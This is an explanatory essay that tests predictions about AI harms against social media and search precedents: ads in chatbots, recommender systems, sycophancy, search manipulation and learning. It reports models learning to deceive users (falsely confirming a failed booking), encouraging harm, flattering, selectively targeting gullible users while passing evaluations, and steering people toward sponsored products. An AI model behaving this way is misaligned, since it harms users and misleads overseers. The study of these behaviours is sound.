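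The comparison with search is fair because both groups faced the same stakes, though a choice of book worth about a dollar is a low-stakes one. People spending their own money on a flight would probably check more carefully. The comparison supports Sanders and Schneier's reason for thinking chatbot ads could be worse than the ads people have learned to scroll past. It also casts doubt on labels as a remedy, as does a finding cited in *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) that product placement still works on people who know about it in advance.

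Language models will follow instructions to steer users in this way. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Wu and colleagues instructed 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. The paper also reports that a short user prompt asking for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, though this defence only helps people who already suspect they are being steered.

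OpenAI has since moved closer to the set-up in the book experiment. In September 2026 it began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. This is open persuasion, because the person has clicked on a labelled ad, but it may still work very well if labels protect people as little as they did in the experiment.

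Researchers are studying how to fit ads into chatbot replies. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different placements of the same ad in 258 conversations and judged which version read more smoothly, which made the ad easier to notice, and which kept the answer more useful. Developers could use such ratings to make ads easy to notice or to hide them.

### Chat histories as targeting data

The surveillance prediction was that a chatbot company could charge more for ads if it targeted them by users' location, preferences or past chats. From the first day of its ad test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and previous ad clicks. By August it also offered geographic targeting, custom audiences (groups of people an advertiser wants to reach) and a "pixel", a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. Social media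 companies built much of their tracking on the same tools. Meta went further in one respect when, in December 2025, it began using people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. People could opt out only by not using the assistant.

OpenAI says that advertisers never see anyone's chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. This doesn't weaken the forecast, because Facebook also made its advertising money mainly by keeping users' data to itself and charging advertisers to target ads with it.

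OpenAI's other limits differ from social media's early practice. Users can turn personalisation off and delete their ad data. The company shows no ads to people it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. Facebook let advertisers target people by their interest in health causes, religion and politics until 2022. Bad publicity about that targeting may be one reason OpenAI was more careful. If so, social media's example has reduced the harm that people used it to predict. The score is "partly", because the data collection and targeting have happened, but nobody has yet documented much harm to users from them.

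### Virality without a feed

The analogy is weakest for virality. A social media post goes viral because software shows it to more people when the first viewers react, whereas a chatbot's reply normally reaches one person. Sanders and Schneier instead predicted that AI would make virality on existing platforms worse by producing falsehoods and fake personas in any quantity. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University had already found more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT.

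Later cases fit this pattern. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers admitted to secretly posting more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some written as invented people, such as a trauma counsellor. But counts from the 2024 elections suggest that the extra AI-generated material persuaded few people who didn't already believe it. The algorithms that spread it were also the social platforms' own.

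AI companies have also built their own feeds of short AI-generated videos. Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched Sora in September 2025. Sora was the closest any AI developer came to copying social media outright, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app.

### How hard is it to leave?

Sanders and Schneier expected an assistant that knew "the ins and outs of your life" to be hard to give up. Since 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, so a long-time user who switches to another chatbot will at first get replies that are less tailored to them.

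In a follow-up, *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) called for a right to move this personal context from one AI service to another. They suggested that regulators could require companies to support such transfers, and warned that users would otherwise be locked in.

Chatbot companies have voluntarily made some user data portable. ChatGPT users can download their conversations. Anthropic lets people import what another chatbot remembers about them, mostly by asking the old chatbot for a summary and pasting it into Claude. This works because the memory is ordinary text, which any language model can read. Facebook users can't move their social network this way, because downloading a list of friends doesn't move those friends to another service. Rival chatbot companies also have good reason to make importing easy, even if the market leader would prefer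 they didn't.

People do switch chatbots. In late February 2026, Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store after a dispute over military uses of AI led some ChatGPT users to call for a boycott. Downloads don't show how many stayed, though, and many people use several chatbots at once. Lock-in may also get stronger as assistants connect to email, calendars and payment accounts, which are harder to move than a page of text. People who think of a chatbot as a friend may not want to switch.

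### One dominant company or several?

ChatGPT dominates the market by number of users. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) cites a report that Altman claimed 800 million weekly users, twice as many as its main competitors combined. By October 2026 the figure was more than 1.2 billion. OpenAI's valuation, which Sanders and Schneier put at about $90 billion, had reached $1.25 trillion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

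ChatGPT's lead has nonetheless shrunk. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that its share of visits to AI chatbot websites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to about 65% a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 5% to more than 20%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the competition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model close in performance to the best American ones, and its free app briefly overtook ChatGPT in the US App Store. Sanders and Schneier themselves point to public and non-profit alternatives, such as the Swiss model Apertus, though few people use them.

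The main reason for the difference is that Sanders and Schneier attributed monopolies to network effects, which are weak for chatbots. A chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends have heard of it. Sanders and Schneier didn't address this disanalogy, which involves what Bartha would call a critical feature.

Concentration could still happen another way. Training and running the best models costs so much that few newcomers can afford it, and OpenAI alone has projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029. Several of its strongest competitors are also the giants that the essay warned about. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine and phones, although in September 2025 the US judge in its search monopoly case, Amit Mehta, barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini as well as for search. A market that starts out competitive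 also may not stay that way. Facebook opened to the public in 2006, when MySpace was far bigger, and overtook it within two years. If a few companies do end up controlling consumer AI, the forecast will have correctly predicted the harm, though probably not how it came about.

### Do subscriptions change the incentives?

The forecast assumes that AI companies will face the same incentives as social media companies. Critics can reply that AI companies get most of their revenue from sources other than advertising. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from ads. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $40 billion in July 2026, with more than half coming from business customers, according to Sacra. Ads, at an annual pace of $1 billion, made up about 2.5% of that total. A company in this position has more to lose if customers stop trusting its answers than it has to gain by letting advertisers influence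 them.

This explains well why OpenAI has kept ads and answers apart so far, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because the ad business grew tenfold between March and August. The average also combines two different groups of customers. The businesses and subscribers who provide most of the revenue see no ads, while the people who see ads pay little or nothing. OpenAI has projected 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, fewer than a fifth of its current weekly users. For users who don't pay, OpenAI's incentives look much more like Facebook's.

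Subscriptions also leave some bad incentives in place. A company that charges by the month still profits from users who find it hard to leave, and any developer that trains a model on user approval may teach it to flatter.

In the 2025 follow-up, Sanders and Schneier listed Anthropic with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as companies "with every incentive to follow the same path as the social platforms". Two months later Anthropic paid for a Super Bowl commercial that attacked ads in AI. Anthropic's promise to forgo ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, which has far more free users to support, and Anthropic could change its mind as OpenAI did. While the two policies last, researchers can compare similar products with different sources of income, which they could never do with social media. If ChatGPT's free version gradually comes to favour advertisers over the next few years and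 Claude doesn't, the business model will be the most likely cause.

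## Recommender systems and AI that changes its users

Sanders and Schneier traced social media's harms to how companies make money, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, traces them to the goal engineers give the software. He argues that a recommender system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable, and that a more capable AI trained on human reactions would do this better.

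### Russell's argument

Most AI research follows what Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls the standard model, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds actions that achieve it. This works for chess but works badly when nobody can write down everything that matters. Russell's clearest example is the software that selects posts on social media, usually to maximise clicks or a similar measure. It can get more clicks by learning what people like, but also by changing what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so pushing users towards the extremes would increase clicks.

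A recommender system can change its users without understanding people or intending anything, because training keeps whichever settings get more clicks, regardless of why.

The book then invites readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do with the same objective. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a machine that subtly influences a person's surroundings and gradually moulds the person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell compares this to how propaganda makes people comply with those in power.

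In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of click-maximising algorithms, but in the essay he suggests only that they "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism". He supports the essay's claim that these algorithms learn to manipulate people by citing a magazine article he co-wrote.

The argument claims that feeds change people, and that they do so because changed people click more. Most of the evidence is about the first claim, but an AI system would share the mechanism only if the second is true.

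### Two policies and ten weeks of clicks

A recommender system can get more clicks by changing what a user likes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system shows someone 100 posts a week. At first this person clicks on 40% of gardening posts and 20% of angry political posts. The click rate for gardening never changes, but each week of angry posts raises the click rate on them by 10 percentage points, up to a limit of 70%. A "match" policy always shows what the user currently likes best, which is gardening. A "shift" policy shows angry posts from the start.

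| Total clicks after | Match | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | 20 |
| 5 weeks | 200 | 200 |
| 10 weeks | 400 | 550 |

The shift policy loses clicks in the first two weeks, catches up by the fifth and is far ahead by the tenth. By then the user clicks on 70 of every 100 posts, so the system's guesses are right much more often. The user may be angrier and may regret it, but the click count doesn't measure that.

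Which policy the system learns depends on the period over which engineers reward it. If they reward it only for this week's clicks, it will settle on the match policy. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), recommender systems have traditionally been *myopic* in this way. But companies increasingly use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a reward, to maximise engagement over a longer period.

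If the user instead clicks on 50% of angry posts at the start, a myopic system will show them too. The feed and the user end up much the same as before, although the later gain in clicks played no part in the choice. Commenters on the forum post *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* raised this objection to Russell, arguing that extreme content gets clicks straight away, so training might favour it even if it had no effect on how predictable people are. We therefore can't tell which explanation is right just by observing that people and their feeds are angry.

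Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, compared the two kinds of system in a simulation. A system trained on long-term engagement drove simulated users' preferences towards a single point, and a myopic one did so less strongly. When the system picked items at random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. The researchers suggest using random selection as a rough estimate of how people's tastes would have changed without a recommender, so that designers can flag systems that shift preferences very differently. But the simulated users changed their preferences according to a formula from earlier research, and real people may not. Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

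### The 2020 feed experiments

The largest experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers measured political attitudes, including *affective polarization*, or hostility towards supporters of the other party.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

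In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea of the *filter bubble*, in which an algorithm surrounds people with views they already hold. They first measured how common such bubbles were among all active adult US Facebook users. The median user got 50.4% of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political, and a similar share was news.

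The researchers then cut like-minded content for part of a sample of 23,377 users. Its share fell to 36.2%, against 53.7% in the control group, for three months. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another, and 0.12 of one is a small effect.)

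Filter bubbles therefore exist in a mild form, but reducing them for three months had little effect. Evidence from YouTube is similar. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked what Americans watched and found that most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful attitudes and often subscribed to the channels. The site's recommendations rarely led other people to these channels.

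These results weaken Russell's claim about the source without refuting it. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the "normal" feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years. If a feed had changed them in 2016, taking it away for three months in 2020 might not change them back.

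### Switching an algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, avoided the second problem. In 2023 users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so some people switched the algorithm on while others switched it off.

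Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, people who had it switched on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither change affected hostility between the parties or which party people supported.

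This is the best evidence that a feed can change its users in a way that outlasts their use of it. But it comes from one platform in one summer, and the people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. It also doesn't show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. They may have drawn more immediate clicks, or the result may reflect the platform owner's preferences, which Gauthier and colleagues mention as a possible influence.

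### Reordering the feed

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept the ranked feed but changed what it contained. They recruited 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is roughly equal to three years of the rise in American partisan hostility. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the final survey.

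*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive comments, posts likely to appeal to both parties, and reliable news. Together they reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being or news knowledge. The 2020 Facebook experiment could not have detected an effect this small, so its null result is compatible with these later findings.

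Both experiments provide evidence on whether polarizing people increases engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. In the longer test, the alternative rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes a day. But Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content raised engagement. If hostility adds few clicks, optimizing for clicks pushes an algorithm less strongly toward making people hostile than Russell supposed.

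Lasting changes in people's preferences are difficult to measure because the software adapts too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests that this was partly because the recommender had learned from people's behaviour during it. Someone who saw only the clicks might have attributed the whole increase to a change in people's tastes.

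### The dispute over adolescent mental health

Researchers disagree about whether social media harmed teenagers, but warnings about AI and children often cite that harm as settled. In a national survey, the share of American high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames the spread of smartphones and social media. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the evidence is correlational, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media differently.

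Researchers also disagree about the size of the correlation. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this figure combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys. They argued that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

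Studies that can separate cause from correlation mostly find small harms, and mostly in people older than the teenagers at issue. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In the 2020 project with Meta, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.04 for those who left Instagram, with the Instagram improvement coming mainly from women under 25.

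*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) called the evidence on social media and adolescent well-being mixed, and it still is. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescent health across the population, but accepted that it could harm some young people.

The college study complicates the use of this harm as a precedent for AI. Facebook had no ranked feed for nearly all of the period the study covers, and the study suggests that the harm came from students comparing themselves with others. If that is right, an algorithm that maximised engagement did not cause the harm, and a chatbot trained to maximise engagement wouldn't necessarily reproduce it.

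### How doubt about feeds affects the forecast

An analogy can be no stronger than the evidence about its source. In the first worked example, *d* was the chance that the mechanism really caused the harm in the source. For Russell's argument, *d* is the chance that feeds change people because changed people click more. Gauthier and colleagues showed a feed changing opinions, but no experiment on a real platform has isolated this mechanism as the cause. So even someone who is sure that social media polarized the public should be unsure how much they can infer from that about AI.

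The forecast also follows from a general point about training, not just from feeds, and researchers can check that point in the target technology. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) notes that even simple prediction software can end up shifting users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how engineers train it. The paper lists long-term planning among the features that make an AI system act more like an agent. In the example with the two policies, long-term planning makes changing the user worthwhile.

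### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

Companies usually train a chatbot partly on ratings from paid annotators, but ratings from users cost nothing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer relies on user ratings. The researchers started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers labelled its replies as liked or disliked and trained it to produce more of the liked kind. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

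The model learned different tricks in different settings:

- **Therapy-style conversations.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking a trip.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice on a risky choice.** Users who went ahead enjoyed it at first and then gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
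- **Political questions.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of them as, for instance, gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

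Two remedies worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they were sure about the weather in New York.

This is good evidence that training on approval can produce a model that pleases people in ways that harm them, but much weaker evidence that such a model will change what people want. The gullible users were gullible from the start, and the model only learned to identify them. The risky-choice setting comes closest to Russell's mechanism, because the model influenced what users did now in order to get a better rating later. But Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic, and the conversations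 were only two turns long. Training over as many as ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour, though they expect better training methods to solve these problems.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after the paper came out, a similar failure reached the public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Users posted examples of the model supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

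In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

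The warning signs were also like those in the experiment. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway.

We don't know how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI hasn't published separate tests of each. Still, OpenAI's account is fairly credible, since the company had good reason to avoid blaming its own training method. GPT-4o also flattered users without being trained for results over weeks or months, much like the myopic system in the worked example, which gives people what they like now.

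### What flattery does to people

Experiments in 2025 began to show whether a flattering model changes its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments in which a total of 1,604 participants considered a personal conflict. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

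Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased.

In both sets of results, people reward the replies that distort their judgement, creating a feedback loop that could favour sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used software to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users tended to rate conversations with the potential for distortion more favourably than others.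 The study could not show whether the people in these conversations later thought or behaved differently.

None of these studies shows a lasting change in what people want. Becoming surer of one's side in a quarrel right after one conversation is a change of belief, and it may fade by the next day. Chatbots can have lasting effects on beliefs when someone designs them to. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. The participants' belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade people, whereas Russell predicts that a model would come to reshape people without such an instruction, because doing so earned it more approval.

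So the prediction needs two sets of scores. Russell gave no figure for the scale and no date, so the table leaves both out.

| Question | AI learns to please users at their expense | AI changes users so that they are easier to please |
|---|---|---|
| Did it occur? | Yes | Unknown |
| Through the predicted mechanism? | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unknown |
| To the predicted people? | Yes | Unknown |

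The first column is the less distinctive part of the argument, since anyone who had watched a salesperson work for tips might have guessed that a chatbot trained on approval would flatter its users. Russell added the forecast in the second column, which has not been settled, partly because it concerns AI that is more capable and plans further ahead than the chatbots of 2025.

A study could test Russell's claim by giving people one of two chatbots for several months, one trained on individual ratings and the other on whether users keep coming back. A third group without a chatbot would show how people's interests change anyway. If the group with the second chatbot developed narrower interests that were easier to satisfy, and kept them after switching to a different chatbot, that would be strong evidence for the claim. AI companies are in the best position to run such a study, and those that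 sell advertising or subscriptions already have a commercial reason to train for return visits.

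## Search engines and AI-written answers

Search engines were a closer precedent than social media for chatbots that answer questions, because people had been asking search engines the same questions for two decades. Critics' main complaints about search engines were that companies game the rankings, that biased rankings can sway voters without their knowledge, that looking things up weakens memory, and that search engines keep readers who would otherwise visit publishers' websites. In 2022, Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington warned that a single AI-written answer would make it harder for people to check what they read.

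Most of these warnings included no dates or figures, so the table leaves out time and scale. It adds a column on whether search engines caused the harm in the first place.

| Harm | Shown for search engines? | Did it occur with AI answers? | Through the predicted mechanism? | To the predicted people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming of results | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not specified |
| Hidden influence on voters | Only in experiments | Unknown | Partly, in experiments | Unknown |
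| Weaker memory and thinking | Weakly | Partly | Partly | Not specified |
| Lost traffic to publishers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Less checking of sources | – | Partly | Partly | Unknown |

### Gaming the answer

*Search engine optimization* means changing a web page, or the links to it, so that the page appears higher in search results. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treated a link to a page as a recommendation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Algorithms We Trust* explains that site owners could therefore raise a page's ranking by publishing something people wanted to link to, or by building fake pages full of links. Pranksters used coordinated links to make President Bush's White House page the top result for "miserable failure".

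This can happen whenever software rates a page by features its owner controls and the owner profits from a high rating. It can also happen with AI systems that answer from the web. They typically run a search, read some of the pages and write an answer based on them, so a site owner can try to influence both which pages the system finds and which it uses. Marketers call this *generative engine optimization*.

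Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how much of an AI system's answer drew on each version. Adding quotations, statistics and citations raised a page's share of the answer by up to about 40%. Repeating keywords, a common tactic in early search engine optimization, had little or no effect. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) automated the process in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content*. They used language models to generate explanations of which pages the models favour, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to fit them. The rewritten pages became more prominent in the answers, which remained about as useful.

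A page can gain from this kind of editing without harming anyone, since a page with relevant statistics may deserve more attention. Harm occurs when a system recommends something worse because someone wrote a page to make it do so. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which web content biased models towards products its author had chosen. It also cites industry reports that companies already try to influence chatbots' recommendations. How often they succeed is much less clear. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a commercial service that writes pages for AI systems to cite, but leaves the question of whether those pages earn more citations to a future trial.

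The old tactics also need adapting. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search relies far more than Google does on third-party sites, and less on companies' own pages. A company may therefore gain less than it used to from polishing its own website, and more from reviews and articles that look independent. A written answer may also leave out the honest results that a reader of a ranked list could see next to the manipulated one.

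### Biased rankings and undecided voters

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) tested whether the order of search results could change votes. In five experiments, 4,556 participants read about the candidates, said whom they would vote for, browsed a mock search engine and then chose again. Everyone could open the same pages, but for some participants the pages favouring one candidate came first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and Epstein has often cited a figure of 80% for some groups.

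In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig accepts that the effect exists but argues that these numbers greatly exaggerate it. Epstein and Robertson's measure adds up the supporters each candidate gained when the ranking favoured that candidate, then divides by the number of supporters the candidates started with. In the first experiment, a ranking that favoured candidate A raised A's support from 8 to 22 in one group of 34, and a ranking that favoured B raised B's support from 23 to 24 in another group of 34. The combined gain is 15 on a starting total of 31, or 48%. But 15 is only 22% of the 68 people involved, and a real search engine could not favour both candidates at once.

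The first four experiments asked Americans about Australian politicians they barely knew. The fifth tested 2,150 voters in India shortly before a real election, and a biased ranking raised the favoured candidate's support by only 2 to 4 percentage points, though even two points could decide a close election. Epstein and Robertson reached the 20% figure by leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The 80% figure is the highest result from many overlapping subgroups, and Zweig points out that with enough subgroups, one will score very high by chance.

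Epstein's group has since repeated the experiments and reports, in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, that the shift grew from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three, on the same disputed measure. Other researchers found, in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), that a ranking's bias helped predict changes of opinion only when people clicked through to the articles. That suggests the order of results matters mainly because it affects what people read.

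Experiments of this kind cannot show that a search company has tilted an election. Epstein's claims that Google favours the left made him popular with American conservatives. In *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (Los Angeles Times, 2019), the information scholar Ramesh Srinivasan said he wasn't convinced conservatives were victims, though he thought the wider question was extremely important.

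If people are swayed by what they read, an answer they can get without clicking might sway more of them. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested this with 1,736 Americans before ChatGPT existed. One biased reply from a simulated Alexa voice assistant shifted voting preferences by more than 40%, and several replies with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. These figures probably overstate the effect in a real election, because the candidates were again Australians little known to the participants. The bias was also crude, as in a related experiment where one answer box began, "Julia Gillard is the better candidate."

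*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, showing 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. The summaries shifted attitudes toward their slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the control group saw no summary, the experiment shows that slanted summaries persuade people, but it did not test whether they do so better than slanted rankings.

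The best evidence for that comparison is the book-choosing experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, 27% of people chose one, which was not significantly more than on the search page. The large effect came only when the chatbot argued for the books. When the researchers told it to hide its intent, its success rate fell from 61% to 41%, and the share of people who noticed any bias fell from 22% to 15%. So the danger of chatbots comes less from what they list first, which was the worry about search, than from their ability to argue for it. The election experiments showed that chatbots can do this in politics too.

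At least one case of tampering has become public. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place, but a subtler change would be much harder to catch. Nobody knows whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

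### From forgetting facts to skipping the thinking

In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and two colleagues published four experiments on what became known as the *Google effect*, the tendency to forget things we expect to be able to look up. In one, 60 people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would erase the statements later recalled about 30% of them, compared with about 20% for those who thought it would save them. In another, people took longer to name the colour of words such as "Google" after being asked hard questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

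Later attempts to repeat these results mostly failed, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*. A large replication project in 2018 could not reproduce the colour-naming result. Sparrow objected that the team had used a different procedure, but a German group that took the objections into account in 2020 also failed. In 2021, researchers in California found that people remembered less of what the computer had saved, but only if a practice run had first shown them that saving worked. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled the wider literature and found more support for the idea, and also found that people who already know a lot are less susceptible.

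The evidence on search engines and memory is a weak basis for predicting harm from AI, and it also concerns a different activity. Someone who looks up a date with a search engine still has to decide how to use it, whereas a chatbot can work out the solution or write the whole essay. If AI causes this kind of harm, it should affect what people learn to do, not just how many facts they remember.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, one group practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a second with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only ordinary materials such as textbooks. The students then took a test on the topic.

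| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | No difference |

The researchers randomly assigned the groups in real classrooms, so this is strong evidence that students learned less of the material when the chatbot would do the exercises for them. It doesn't show that the chatbot damaged their ability to think. The tutoring version avoided the loss but didn't raise test scores.

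A much smaller study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT (2025), got more attention. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Connectivity between brain regions was strongest in the group that used neither, weaker in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a final session, some of them wrote without the tool and still seemed less engaged, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

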